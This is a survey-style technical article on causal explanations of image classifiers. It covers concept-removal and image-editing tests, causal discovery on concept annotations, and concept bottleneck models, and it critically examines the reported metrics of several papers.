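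The report on macaws has the same problem. The language model concluded from the small drops for the beak and the eye that the classifier doesn't rely mainly on them. But a region called "tropical bird" presumably includes both. A small drop also doesn't show that a part is irrelevant, because the remaining parts may be enough to identify the object, as Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) point out using a car's headlights in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*.

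Russo and colleagues tested OCCAM on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The main baseline was CE-FAM, which needs access to the network's internals and chooses from a fixed vocabulary. On 15,380 images from Broden, a collection with labelled objects, parts, materials and colours, they removed the regions that each method had selected. The average drop covers all the removed concepts in an image, and the largest drop covers only the most influential one:

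| Classifier | Average drop, CE-FAM | Average drop, OCCAM | Largest drop, CE-FAM | Largest drop, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

OCCAM produced at least one usable region for 99.6% of the images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM. Its lead in the size of the score drops is harder to interpret, because removing more of an image tends to lower the score more, and the test excluded only regions that covered at least 99% of the image. A method that proposes more concepts also has more chances to produce a large maximum drop.

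Another weakness is that the averaging formula counts every rise in the score as zero. If removing a concept lowers the score by 20% in one picture and raises it by 20% in another, the recorded average is a drop of 10%. Random disturbances from the inpainting would therefore look like evidence that the concepts matter.

A second test compared the regions with outlines drawn on 12,419 ImageNet-S photographs. OCCAM located the concept in 66 to 68% of cases for all three classifiers, while CE-FAM did so in 74%, 53% and 78%. OCCAM's results hardly vary because its outlines come from the segmentation program SAM3 and not from the classifier, although Russo and colleagues combined them with Grad-CAM maps for this test only. The test therefore measures the quality of SAM3's segmentation more than the quality of the explanations.

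To evaluate the ontology, the researchers had a language model write reports on five classes from the same measurements, supplied as plain text, a flat data file or an ontology. Four other language models and 30 people rated how well the reports fitted a set of images. Reports written from the ontology averaged 4.78 out of 5, compared with 4.31 for plain text, but the gap was smaller among the human raters (4.70 to 4.55). A report can fit the images well and still be wrong about the classifier.

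Finally, Russo and colleagues found the three most influential concepts for each of four CLIP models and a similar network, SigLIP, and removed them from the input images, starting with the least influential of the three. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 78% to 29% after the first removal and to 14% after all three. The CLIP models ended at 7 or 8%. These drops are hard to interpret without a comparison that removes random regions of the same size. If the removed region is the object the label names, the label is no longer correct, and a good classifier should stop predicting it.

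For pictures of volleyball, the concepts that influenced SigLIP included "youth". Given that word, a segmentation program can only select the young people, so removing the concept deletes the players. The face method would keep the players and make them older. OCCAM cannot test the effect of age alone, because age has no region of its own in the image.

### What removal programs leave behind

Russo and colleagues checked the inpainting with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two collections of images. The distance between the original and edited images was 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S. They concluded that the drops in the score reflect causal effects rather than damage to the images.

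A small distance from the original images does not show that the removal worked, because a program that removed nothing would score a perfect 0. *ClickRemoval* (2026), which presents an object-removal tool, calls the original image an unsuitable reference for FID because it still contains the object. *PROVE* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, says that standard similarity measures barely penalise a leftover shadow, which covers few pixels, and can give failed removals nearly perfect scores.

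*OSOR* (2026) compares such failures across several removal programs and reports that CLIPAway often invents new content in the gap, while AttentiveEraser leaves shadows and reflections. *ERASCORE* (2026) describes the first problem as a general risk of inpainting methods such as LaMa, which may fill the hole with a new object instead of continuing the background. If LaMa replaced a removed car with another vehicle, OCCAM might record almost no effect for "car", even if the classifier depended on that concept.

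Whether a leftover shadow is an error depends on the effect being measured. The shadow should stay when measuring a car's direct effect, even if the picture looks odd, but should be removed along with the car when measuring its total effect. Object-removal tools are designed to produce natural-looking scenes, so they increasingly remove shadows along with objects. As these tools improve, OCCAM's measurements may shift from direct effects towards total effects, even if OCCAM itself doesn't change.

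### What face editors change by accident

Face editors have the opposite weakness of changing too much. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six current editors on portraits from CelebA and a second celebrity collection. The editors followed four instructions in a row on each portrait, such as changing the hair colour and then adding a hat. They made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Several changed the hair colour when asked to change only the hairstyle. The count covers only hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and the direction of the head, so it would miss an added wrinkle or a change of make-up.

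Unrequested changes can also differ between groups of people. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) had three editors apply 20 instructions to each of 84 portraits, producing 5,040 images. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour. According to two AI models that scored the results, the editors lightened the skin in 62 to 71% of the images. The rate was 72 to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. Human raters saw less lightening on average in a sample of 500 images but confirmed the difference between groups.

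An error of this kind could produce a false finding of bias in a classifier. Bjøru and colleagues found that grey hair changed the age label for 58% of men and 18% of women. The classifier may treat the two groups differently, but StarGAN may also have drawn grey hair more convincingly on men because more of its examples of grey hair were men. They admit that the portraits with grey hair were of poorer quality and that this may have affected some labels. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark that checks whether an edit succeeds and whether it preserves the rest of the image. The benchmark includes edits that go against stereotypes.

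Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge another side effect of StarGAN. It represents age only as "young" or "old", so it may make a middle-aged person look slightly younger even when the instruction leaves "young" unchanged. This small shift could change the classifier's label, and the method would attribute the new label to whatever concept the instruction did change.

Making edits realistic does little to prevent such errors. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) edited retinal scans to show a different stage of disease. Three editing methods produced high-quality images with similar success. Four clinically trained readers judged whether pairs of scans showed the same eye. They more often thought the edited scan came from a different eye with one method, which was tuned only for realism and successful edits. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual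 Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) similarly warns that an edited X-ray can satisfy the request while another finding changes or a medical device moves.

Other edits change too little. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, had one program change the backgrounds of photographs and another approve the results. At most 0.3% of the edits damaged the main object, but only 14 to 43% of the approved edits changed the type of background. If a background's true effect on a score is 0.4 and only 30% of the edits work, the measured average effect could be as low as 0.12.

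### Checks that suit each effect

Ding and colleagues check each edit with a program that outlines the target and accepts the edit only if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline change and fewer than 30% of those outside do. Edits that fail twice do not count. Two human annotators agreed with the program in 90% and 95% of cases. The 30% limit is generous, since an unintended beard or pair of earrings would easily pass. The check also suits only the direct effect, because it would reject an edit that correctly changed consequences far from the target.

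Measuring a total effect requires checking the edited images against the causal graph. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) defines a correct edit as one that changes the chosen attribute and keeps everything that attribute does not cause the same. An edit to a person's sex may therefore change a beard, but not the person's identity. Annotators checked the edited portraits for sex and for attributes that should have stayed the same, including blond and grey hair. This check can catch editing errors but not errors in the graph, because a wrong graph would give the annotators the wrong list of attributes that should stay the same.

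A placebo edit can reveal disturbances that come from the editing itself. To find out which edits affect a classifier, Alavi first compared them with simple pixel changes. This test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When he compared edits with placebos instead, the false confirmations fell to zero, although he introduced this correction only after seeing the problem. For OCCAM, a placebo could be removing an unimportant patch of the same size. For the face method, it could be a portrait that StarGAN redraws with every concept unchanged.

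### Cars that hover

No check can help if the required picture has no natural counterpart. The direct effect of a car's wheels is the difference in score between pictures of the car with and without them, with everything else unchanged. In most photographs of cars without visible wheels, a hedge or another car hides them, which is a further change to the picture. No real car drives along a road without wheels, so an editor could draw it hovering, lower it onto the asphalt or blur the space underneath. If the original car scored 0.9 and the classifier gave these edits 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the effect of the wheels would be 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2, depending on the edit.

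The face study contains a similar case. Adding stubble changed the label from "unattractive" to "attractive" for 13.9% of young women. The study gives no figure for removing stubble from women, presumably because none of the women in the test portraits had it. StarGAN therefore had few or no examples of women with stubble to learn from. The classifier may have been responding to the stubble or to other changes StarGAN made to those faces.

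The total effect avoids some of these pictures because it gives each combination the weight it has in the causal model. When the car body disappears, the wheels usually disappear with it, leaving an ordinary empty road. But this makes the total effect a poor guide to whether the classifier uses the body or the wheels. Separating the two requires pictures in which one appears without the other, and editors have the fewest examples of such pictures to learn from.

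## Learning a causal graph for a classifier already trained

Researchers can avoid the errors that image editors introduce by using unedited photographs. They take photographs in which people have already labeled the concepts, record the classifier's output for each one, and run a causal discovery program on the labels and outputs. The program searches for a causal graph that ends in the output, inferring the arrows from statistical patterns instead of experiments.

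### What independence tests can settle

Many causal discovery programs test whether two variables are independent, and whether they become independent among cases that share the same value of a third. In the street example, shadows and open shops go together overall, but not among daylight hours alone or dark hours alone. Four graphs connect shadows and shops only through daylight:

| Graph | Shadows and shops overall | Within daylight hours |
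|---|---|---|
| shadows ← daylight → shops | related | unrelated |
| shadows → daylight → shops | related | unrelated |
| shadows ← daylight ← shops | related | unrelated |
| shadows → daylight ← shops | unrelated | related |

The observed pattern rules out the fourth graph. It also rules out a direct arrow between shadows and shops, unless two influences cancel exactly. The other three graphs remain possible, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. For example, suppose shadows appear half the time and cause daylight, which has probability 0.9 with shadows and 0.1 without them, while daylight affects the shops as before. This model produces the same percentages as the true one, but it implies that painting shadows on the pavement would make daylight more likely.

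Choosing among the remaining graphs requires an experiment, an assumption about noise like the one used in the car-and-wheels study, or background knowledge (such as the fact that shadows do not cause daylight).

The tests also depend on which variables the data include. The PC algorithm, a classic method, assumes that no common causes are missing. Without daylight in the data, PC would link shadows and shops directly, and every graph it allowed would make one a cause of the other. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) drops this assumption and can mark a link as the result of a hidden common cause.

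### Links that end in the output

Sani and colleagues (2020, revised 2023) use FCI to explain classifiers whose inner workings are hidden. Their method needs the classifier's output for each image and a record of the concepts in that image, and it assumes that the output cannot cause the image's contents. An auditor could apply it to a list of outputs without running the classifier.

They allow for hidden common causes because any list of concepts may leave out one that the classifier responds to.

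FCI can connect a concept Z to the output in several ways:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → output | Z is a cause of the output |
| Z ↔ output | Z is not a cause, but an unrecorded common cause affects both |
| Z ∘→ output | Z is a cause, or there is an unrecorded common cause, or both |
| no link | Z and the output are independent, at least among pictures that agree on certain other concepts |

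An arrow does not show how large an effect is or whether it is direct, and a missing link does not rule out an effect. For example, if a car body changes the output only through the presence of wheels, and both concepts are on the list, the graph will have no link between the body and the output, even though the body's total effect may be large.

### Circles, triangles and a missing bar

Sani and colleagues first tested the method on artificial pictures containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. One network detected all four shapes, each with at least 97.8% accuracy, and a simple formula turned the detections into a label. The formula's coefficients confirmed that the label depended only on the two kinds of bar. The label was correct for 77.89% of 20,000 pictures.

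The researchers then left the horizontal bar off the list of concepts, as an auditor might do by mistake. Horizontal bars make triangles more likely, so triangles were correlated with the output although the formula ignored them. FCI had to work out the graph from circles, triangles, vertical bars and the output:

1. It starts with a link between every pair of variables.
2. It deletes a link if the two variables are independent, either overall or among pictures that agree on some of the other variables. Circles are independent of both vertical bars and the output, so those two links disappear.
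3. It looks for two unlinked variables that are both linked to a third. Circles and the output are independent overall, and both are linked to triangles. If triangles affected the output, circles would be related to it too, so the link between triangles and the output gets an arrowhead at the triangle end.
4. It applies the background rule. The output cannot cause triangles, so the link gets a second arrowhead and becomes triangle ↔ output.

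Circles provide a natural experiment for testing whether triangles affect the classifier's output. In the formulas that generated the pictures, a circle raises the chance of a triangle from 12% to 33% without a horizontal bar and from 55% to 82% with one. The average output is the same with or without a circle, so triangles cannot be affecting it.

FCI gave the vertical bar only the ambiguous link, ∘→. Here "both" is correct, because the vertical bar affects the output, and the true label makes both kinds of bar more likely. To turn the link into a definite arrow, FCI would need another variable that points into the vertical bar and is related to the output only through it. The method therefore ruled out the triangle as a cause of the output but could not establish that the vertical bar is one.

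This test has ground truth for the classifier's graph. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained a network directly on similar pictures and could not be sure that it used the shapes that determined the true label. The new test is still easy. The network detects the shapes almost perfectly, and the circle happens to be unrelated to the output, whereas few features of a bird are likely to be unrelated to its species.

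### Birds and lungs

Sani and colleagues used the Caltech-UCSD collection of 11,788 bird pictures for the first test on photographs. Annotators had recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes for the pictures. The researchers grouped the species into nine kinds, such as gulls and sparrows, and kept 3,538 pictures. An 18-layer ResNet classified 86.57% of the test pictures correctly. Many combinations of attributes were rare, so the researchers merged the 312 attributes into 26 with a few values each, combining attributes such as blue, yellow and red wings into one value.

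They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each concept came out as a cause or possible cause. In the 2023 version, the most stable concepts were size, eye colour and bill shape. In the earlier version, they were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. The reported accuracy of the network is the same in both versions, but the threshold of the independence tests changed from 0.05 to 0.00001, so a link needed much stronger evidence to survive. (The later text still names wing shape and wing pattern as important in one passage.)

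Resampling therefore tests whether the results are stable under random variation in the data, but not whether they are stable under different settings. The researchers describe both lists as intuitively salient features of birds, so plausibility gives no reason to prefer one. The count also combines definite arrows with ambiguous links, so a concept could reach 100% without FCI ever establishing that it is a cause.

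Accurate classifiers create a further difficulty. Suppose the species determines a bird's bill and eye colour, apart from some unrelated variation, and the classifier nearly always gets the species right. Among pictures with the same output, bill and eye colour will then be almost independent, as they would be if the output caused both. The background rule excludes this explanation, so the arrowheads at the output come from the rule and may contradict the tests. More generally, an accurate classifier's outputs are almost the same as the true labels, so a graph learned from them may describe the labels more than the classifier.

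The second test used 120 chest X-rays with pneumonia and 119 without, along with seven findings that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. The network's reported accuracy was 74.55%, which is not possible with the 50 test images the paper mentions but would match 41 correct out of 55. Over 100 resamples, the stable possible causes were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and infiltration (a substance such as fluid or pus filling part of the lung). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

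The choice of X-rays weakens this evidence. Sani and colleagues took the healthy images from those whose reports listed no findings, so none of them had any of the seven findings. Any finding common among the pneumonia patients would therefore correlate with a reasonably accurate classifier's output, whether or not the classifier responded to it. FCI has symbols for correlations that come from how cases were selected, but Sani and colleagues set these symbols aside as irrelevant to their purposes.

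An arrow in a learned causal graph is easier to trust if someone can confirm it by editing the image. Sani and colleagues describe how Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it. After someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the service labelled the same object "monocular". This comparison used only one picture, but it did not require causal discovery.

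### Concepts named by crowd workers

Both of these image collections came with annotations, but in *CHIME*, Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022) asked people to name the concepts. A program highlighted the pixels to which the classifier's output was most sensitive, and paid workers described the objects or parts they saw there, with their colours and shapes. Fifty-eight people produced 565 annotations of 275 images, with one person per image.

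Biswas and colleagues tried two ways of building the graph. One used a fixed template in which each object affects its colour, its shape and the label, and colour and shape also affect the label. The other used an algorithm that learns the direction of the arrows from the data, two variables at a time. They then used linear regression to estimate each concept's effect on the output, adjusting for the confounders in the graph.

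To create a known answer, the researchers trained two networks, Inception V3 and SqueezeNet, on kitchen utensils with deliberate biases. Table cutlery was bronze on a black background, fish slices lay on green and teaspoons on yellow. With the template, the strongest concepts for Inception V3 were:

| Class | Background in training | Five strongest concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Table cutlery | black | light bronze, black, knife, butter knife, brown |
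| Fish slice | green | spatula, blue, guitar keychain, gold, fish knife |
| Teaspoon | yellow | teaspoon, green, yellow, spoon, bronze |

Biswas and colleagues conclude that the method can uncover the biases. It clearly did so for cutlery, but for teaspoons, yellow ranks below green, which was the background of another class. For fish slices, green is missing, and blue, which the experimenters had added to a few pictures as noise, ranks second. The template is also wrong about the backgrounds, because it implies that a teaspoon makes the surface behind it yellow, when the experimenters paired the two.

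Results on the other measures of success are weaker. One test was whether the networks were right more often on images with the five strongest concepts than on images with the five weakest. Under the template, this held for 43% of images with Inception V3 and 57% with SqueezeNet. Under the pairwise algorithm, the figures were 37.5% and 49.8%. A meaningless ranking should score about 50%, or less if there are ties. The researchers suggest that the networks may have used concepts that nobody annotated.

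In another test, they searched the web for new pictures showing a class's strongest concepts and checked whether the network assigned them to that class. Depending on the settings, the expected class ranked first for 34 to 41% of the pictures and in the top two for 68 to 74%. If the networks were choosing among three classes, random guessing would give 33% and 67%.

The order of the strongest concepts also differed between the two kinds of graph. For one version of the cutlery class, similar concepts appeared in nearly opposite order. The data are the words that one person chose for each set of highlighted patches, so a different person or highlighting program might have led to a different graph.

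### A second model that imitates the first

In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) train a second model to reproduce a classifier's scores through a concept graph, leaving the classifier unchanged. Experts or a causal discovery program supply the graph, in which the classifier's score must not cause any concept.

A neural network first reads the picture and produces one number u_k between 0 and 1 for each concept k, which stands for everything outside the graph that affects the concept. The model then works through the graph from causes to effects. In its simpler form, it computes the probability of each concept as

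ĉ_k = σ( b_k + σ⁻¹(u_k) + Σ_j w_jk σ⁻¹(ĉ_j) ),

where the sum runs over the direct causes j of concept k, w_jk is the strength of each arrow and b_k is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ⁻¹ reverses it. A similar equation without u gives the imitated score. Training adjusts all the coefficients until the concepts match the annotations and the final number matches the classifier's score.

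To explain a picture, the program sets one concept to a high or low value and recomputes the score. Moreira and colleagues call the difference the total effect. But they describe the last step as holding the other concepts fixed, which would make the difference a direct effect.

One test used the same bird collection, with a classifier that had to recognise warblers, and another used online purchases, some of them fraudulent. The measure of success, called fidelity, was 1 minus the average absolute difference between the imitated and the real score. For the birds, the results on test pictures were:

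| Imitating model | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Concept graph, same arrow strengths for every picture | 94.3% |
| Concept graph, arrow strengths vary by picture | 98.8% |
| Concepts without a graph (a concept bottleneck model) | 93.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 96.3% |

The 98.8% is not a fair comparison, because that version receives the classifier's real score as an input, as Moreira and colleagues acknowledge. The other figures are less impressive than they look, because only 12.6% of the pictures show warblers. If the classifier's average score is close to that share, a model that always answers 0 has a fidelity of about 87%.

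Fidelity hardly depended on the graph. Moreira and colleagues compared graphs learned by three causal discovery programs with a trivial graph that had no arrows between concepts. With fixed arrow strengths, the learned graphs reached 92.8%, 93.9% and 94.3% fidelity, and the trivial graph reached 93.8%. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated selections of the best model. High fidelity is therefore no evidence for the arrows between concepts, although those arrows determine any total effect.

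A close imitation can even use the wrong concept. Suppose a classifier outputs "car" whenever a picture contains a car body, and its imitator outputs "car" whenever a picture contains wheels. If wheels are present in 90% of pictures with a body and 10% of the others, as in the earlier example, the two agree on 90% of all pictures. But if somebody edits out the body and leaves the wheels, they disagree every time. Agreement on ordinary photographs therefore does not test a causal explanation, which is a claim about altered ones.

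### Cutting connections inside the network

The causal graph of the network itself is known, because its units and connections are part of the program. A researcher can also change any of them exactly. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) use this to find the units that matter for a class.

Their program starts at the output for one class, such as the digit 3. For each unit in the previous layer, it multiplies the weight of the unit's connection to that output by a factor β and records the change in the score over many images. Setting β to 0 cuts the connection, and setting it to 0.5 halves the connection's strength. A unit counts as necessary for the class if the score falls significantly, and as a distraction if the score rises significantly. The necessary units become the targets for the next layer back, and the program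 continues towards the input. In a small network for handwritten digits, it found eight relevant units in the second layer for the digit 3.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the method on that network and on four larger ones trained on ImageNet. They repeated the search 1,000 times with different values of β, and 98 to 100% of the selected units appeared every time. They take this as evidence that the graphs are reliable.

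In the last layer, the agreement follows from arithmetic. The class score before the final conversion to probabilities is a weighted sum, so weakening the connection from unit j changes it by

(β − 1) w_j a_j,

where w_j is the weight and a_j is the unit's activation for the image. The factor β − 1 is the same for every image. It multiplies the average change and its standard error equally, so it cancels out of the significance test, and the same units pass whatever the value of β. In earlier layers the network is not linear, so stability there is more informative.

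In a second test, Ahmad and colleagues masked the units the program had ranked highest for each of ten ImageNet classes. Masking fewer than 20% of them drastically reduced all four networks' accuracy on that class. They also report that masking irrelevant connections could correct some wrong predictions without retraining. These are interventions on the classifier itself, using images that were not used in the search. But the program had chosen the units because weakening them lowers the score, so some fall in accuracy was likely. Masking the same number of random units would show how much of the fall is specific to the chosen ones.

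The method's weakness is that its units have no names. Ahmad and colleagues say they did not aim for abstractions people can interpret, and they suggest using the graphs to monitor and repair networks. A single unit may respond to part of a wolf's head, a patch of fur and something nobody has noticed. A graph over such units can describe the network accurately without showing whether the snow affected the classification.

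*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the whole network is already a causal model, so a very complex explanation of it would serve little purpose. The useful graphs are smaller, and search programs usually find only approximately optimal versions of them.

### Testing whether a graph is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model actually works. This differs from the faithfulness assumption in causal discovery, which excludes exact cancellations. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) points out that any measure of faithfulness depends on which simplified model stands in for the explanation and how its output is compared with the real model's. The warbler test shows why the method of comparison matters, since a model that always answers 0 has a low average error but misses every warbler.

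Researchers can make a stricter comparison if they can access the network's internals. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as a simpler causal graph predicts. For example, if a group of units represents "wheels" and the graph has an arrow from wheels to the output, copying that group's state from a picture with wheels into a run on a picture without them should affect the output as adding wheels would.

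*CAuSE* (2025) uses such interventions to train a model that explains, in plain language, classifiers that take images and text together. The explaining model must match both the classifier's ordinary outputs and its responses to the swaps, which goes further than the imitation in DiConStruct. CAuSE scored highest in most cases on a measure of causal agreement, though its explanations sounded less plausible than some others. The high scores are partly a result of the training, which rewards a similar kind of agreement.

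More than one explanation can pass such a test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks under controlled conditions and found that explanations were not unique at any stage of the process, even when the criteria included interventions on internal states. The problem resembles that of the three graphs of daylight, shadows and shops, except that here experiments were available. The networks' wiring was known, but which simpler algorithm it carries out remained open, because the answer depends on how one groups the units and what one takes each group to represent.

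*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) identifies a different problem. Partial explanations are difficult to judge because, under the standard definition, a simple causal model either is a correct abstraction of a network or is not. A graph of 26 bird attributes would almost certainly fail an exact test, since the network also responds to lighting, background and details the annotators did not record. The failure would not show whether the graph was nearly right or useless.

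Annotators may also describe the pictures using concepts that the classifier does not use. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), which studies language models that classify text, tries to avoid outside sources by having the model under study name the concepts, label which of them each text contains, and write altered versions of the texts. A causal discovery program then builds a graph of the concepts and the model's predictions, in which two concepts may each affect the other.

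The paper concludes that the graph reflects the model's internal reasoning rather than a process in the world. Taking the concepts from the model removes annotator error, but it assumes that the model classifies with the same concepts it outputs when prompted. An image classifier that returns only labels cannot output concepts, so they must come from another source unless its designers build them in from the start.

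## Building a concept graph into the classifier

Designers can make a classifier use named concepts by giving it no other route to the label. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, works in two steps. A neural network called the encoder predicts concepts from the image, such as "fluid around the lungs", and a second function computes the label from those predictions alone:

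P(label, concepts | image) = P(label | concepts) × P(concepts | image).

If the program reports fluid where there is none, a radiologist can correct that concept, and the program then recomputes the label. The designers specified which concepts feed the label, so causal discovery isn't needed to find those connections.

### Coughing and smoking

An ordinary concept bottleneck model has a flat graph, in which every concept has an arrow to the label and none has an arrow to another concept. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such a graph can mislead. A program that diagnoses lung cancer uses the concepts "cough" and "smoker". A reader who sees both listed as causes of the diagnosis might think that coughing less would reduce the risk of cancer. Smoking causes lung cancer, but coughing is an effect of the disease.

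The flat graph is still a correct description of the classifier. Suppose that

score = 0.1 + 0.3 × (smoker) + 0.4 × (cough).

A smoker with a cough then scores 0.8. Effective cough medicine would lower the score to 0.4 without changing the tumour. Someone who read the classifier's graph as the data-generating graph would wrongly conclude that the medicine treats the tumour.

A flat graph also prevents a correction to one concept from updating the others. Smoke and fire usually occur together, but a user who changes "fire" from absent to present has to correct "smoke" separately.

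De Felice and colleagues want the two graphs to match. They call a model causally reliable if the structure of its decision-making is consistent with the causal mechanisms behind what it predicts. A model that visibly uses both a digit and its colour to decide whether the digit is even would be transparent but not causally reliable, because colour doesn't affect whether a number is even.

This agreement has a drawback in diagnosis. Their implementation computes the label only from its direct and indirect causes and discards all other concepts. For lung cancer, that would keep "smoker" and drop coughing and X-ray abnormalities, which are effects of the disease and often the best evidence for it. Any evidence of the tumour in the image could then affect the label only by bypassing the named concepts.

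### From a list of names to a graph

Experts can supply the concepts and the graph, but De Felice and colleagues also built a program that produces both:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, lists features that would help to recognise the label. The program drops names longer than 50 characters, near-duplicates and concepts that no training image resembles.
2. A version of CLIP trained on medical images measures how closely each image matches each concept's name. The program sorts the results into two clusters, "present" and "absent".
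3. Greedy Equivalence Search, a causal discovery algorithm, starts with no arrows and keeps adding the one that most improves a score for how well the graph fits the data. When no addition helps, it removes arrows in the same way. It leaves a link undirected if the data cannot settle the direction.
4. For each undirected link, the language model reads passages retrieved from web pages and scientific papers. It then answers whether changing the first concept would change the second, the reverse, or neither. The program asks ten times and takes the most frequent answer, and "neither" deletes the link.

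Only the chest X-rays needed the first two steps, because the other image collections came with annotations. This makes the X-ray concepts the least certain, since clustering always produces two groups, even for a concept that is present in every image.

### One portrait through the equations

The encoder computes a list of numbers u_i, called an embedding, for each concept and for the label. A concept without causes in the graph gets its value directly from its embedding. Every other value is a weighted sum of its direct causes,

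V_i = Σ_j θ_ij V_j,

where a second network computes the weights θ_ij from u_i. The weights can therefore differ from image to image, which allows simple sums to imitate complicated relationships.

Suppose a graph for portraits has arrows from "smiling" to "high cheekbones" and from both to the label "attractive". A positive value means that a property is present, and a negative one that it is absent. (The real program also converts each sum into a probability along the way.) For one portrait, the encoder gives smiling a value of 2. The weight from smiling to cheekbones is 0.5, and the weights into the label are 0.5 for smiling and 1 for cheekbones:

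cheekbones = 0.5 × 2 = 1,

label = 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2.

The function σ turns 2 into a probability of 0.88 for "attractive". If a user then sets smiling to −2, cheekbones become −1, the label becomes −2 and the probability falls to 0.12. In a flat model with the same weights into the label, cheekbones would stay at 1, the label would be 0 and the probability would be 0.5. The built-in graph therefore gives the total effect of smiling, while the flat model gives only the direct effect.

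De Felice and colleagues do not claim "to identify the true structural functions", but they say that their approximation, together with the graph, is enough to compute reliable interventions.

One of their own examples, based on artificial patient data about lung disease, gives reason for doubt. The program gives a patient a probability of lung cancer close to 1 but predicts no breathlessness, because the arrow from "tuberculosis or lung cancer" to breathlessness has a strongly negative weight for this patient. The arrow itself is correct, since both diseases make breathlessness more likely. But if a user switched the disease off and the weights stayed the same, the program would raise the probability of breathlessness when it should lower it.

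### Digits, portraits, birds and X-rays

De Felice and colleagues compared their model with a network that has no concepts and with several flat models. In a concept embedding model, each concept comes with an embedding computed from the image. A stochastic concept bottleneck model also learns correlations between concepts. The percentages of correct labels on the image collections were:

| Model | Coloured digits | Portraits | Birds | Chest X-rays |
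|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 91.2 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 80.0 |
| Concept bottleneck (linear) | 93.9 | 71.1 | 56.8 | 76.6 |
| Concept embedding | 93.7 | 74.7 | 56.2 | 80.1 |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 94.0 | 72.2 | 59.9 | 78.4 |
| Causally reliable | 94.2 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 80.5 |

The labels were odd or even for the digits, "mouth slightly open" for the portraits and pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) for the X-rays. The causally reliable model loses little or no accuracy compared with the network without concepts. It clearly beats the ordinary bottleneck on portraits and X-rays, but so does the concept embedding model, whose graph is flat, so most of that gain probably comes from the embeddings rather than the graph.

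Only the coloured digits have a known graph to compare with. It has a single arrow, from the number to whether it is even. A flat model adds a false arrow from colour. Judging by its error score, the search found the right link but not its direction, which the language model then supplied.

Even this arrow is not causal by the standard that Chalupka and colleagues apply to pixels and features, because being even is part of being the number 4. The bird collection has the same weakness, because the researchers computed its label, "survival", from three other properties that they had also defined themselves. For example, they counted a bird as camouflaged if its tail or back was spotted, striped or multicoloured.

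The larger tests of the graph used artificial tables of data from five published networks, with no images. On the lung-disease network, which has 8 true arrows, a flat graph made 11 mistakes, the search alone made 3, and the search with the language model made 1. On a weather network with 66 true arrows, the figures were 117, 22 and 22, so the language model did not reduce the number of mistakes. It helped most on a protein network, where it cut the mistakes from 17 to 7. But the researchers seem to have given it the paper that network comes from, so some of the correct arrows may have been taken from the paper.

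The language model was a poor substitute for the search. When it built the whole graph for an insurance network by itself, it was wrong about all 351 pairs of variables.

### Correcting a concept

After training, De Felice and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the correct values, starting at the top of the graph, and measured accuracy on everything further down. Their model improved more than the others, with fewer corrections. Its design should produce this result, since correcting a concept in an ordinary bottleneck model changes no other concept. Corrections affected label accuracy about equally in all the models, so the advantage lies mainly in the intermediate concepts. This matters if people read those concepts as an explanation.

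For the debiasing test, the researchers coloured every odd training digit green and every even one red or blue, then reversed the colours in the test images. All the models failed, including the causally reliable one, because the encoders had learned to rely on colour. But when the researchers supplied the correct number, the causally reliable model improved the most, to about 90% accuracy.

The search had linked colour to evenness, and the language model had deleted the link. The deletion is right for numbers in general but wrong for these training images, because the experimenters' program chose the colour according to whether the digit was odd. The mistake does no harm here, since an arrow from "odd" to "green" would make colour an effect of the label, and the method discards effects.

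An accuracy of 90% is also surprisingly low, because the program is given the correct digit, and the digit determines whether the number is even. A weighted sum with fixed weights could get every case right, so the remaining errors must come from weights that vary with the image, presumably because colour affects them.

### What reaches the label without a name

Information leakage means that concept predictions carry information beyond what the concepts' names indicate, and it can happen in an ordinary bottleneck model. Suppose the encoder gives "wheels" a value of 0.95 for cars and 0.85 for bicycles. A label function that outputs "car" above 0.9 will distinguish the two. The explanation will list "wheels", although both vehicles have wheels and the real difference is not one of the named concepts.

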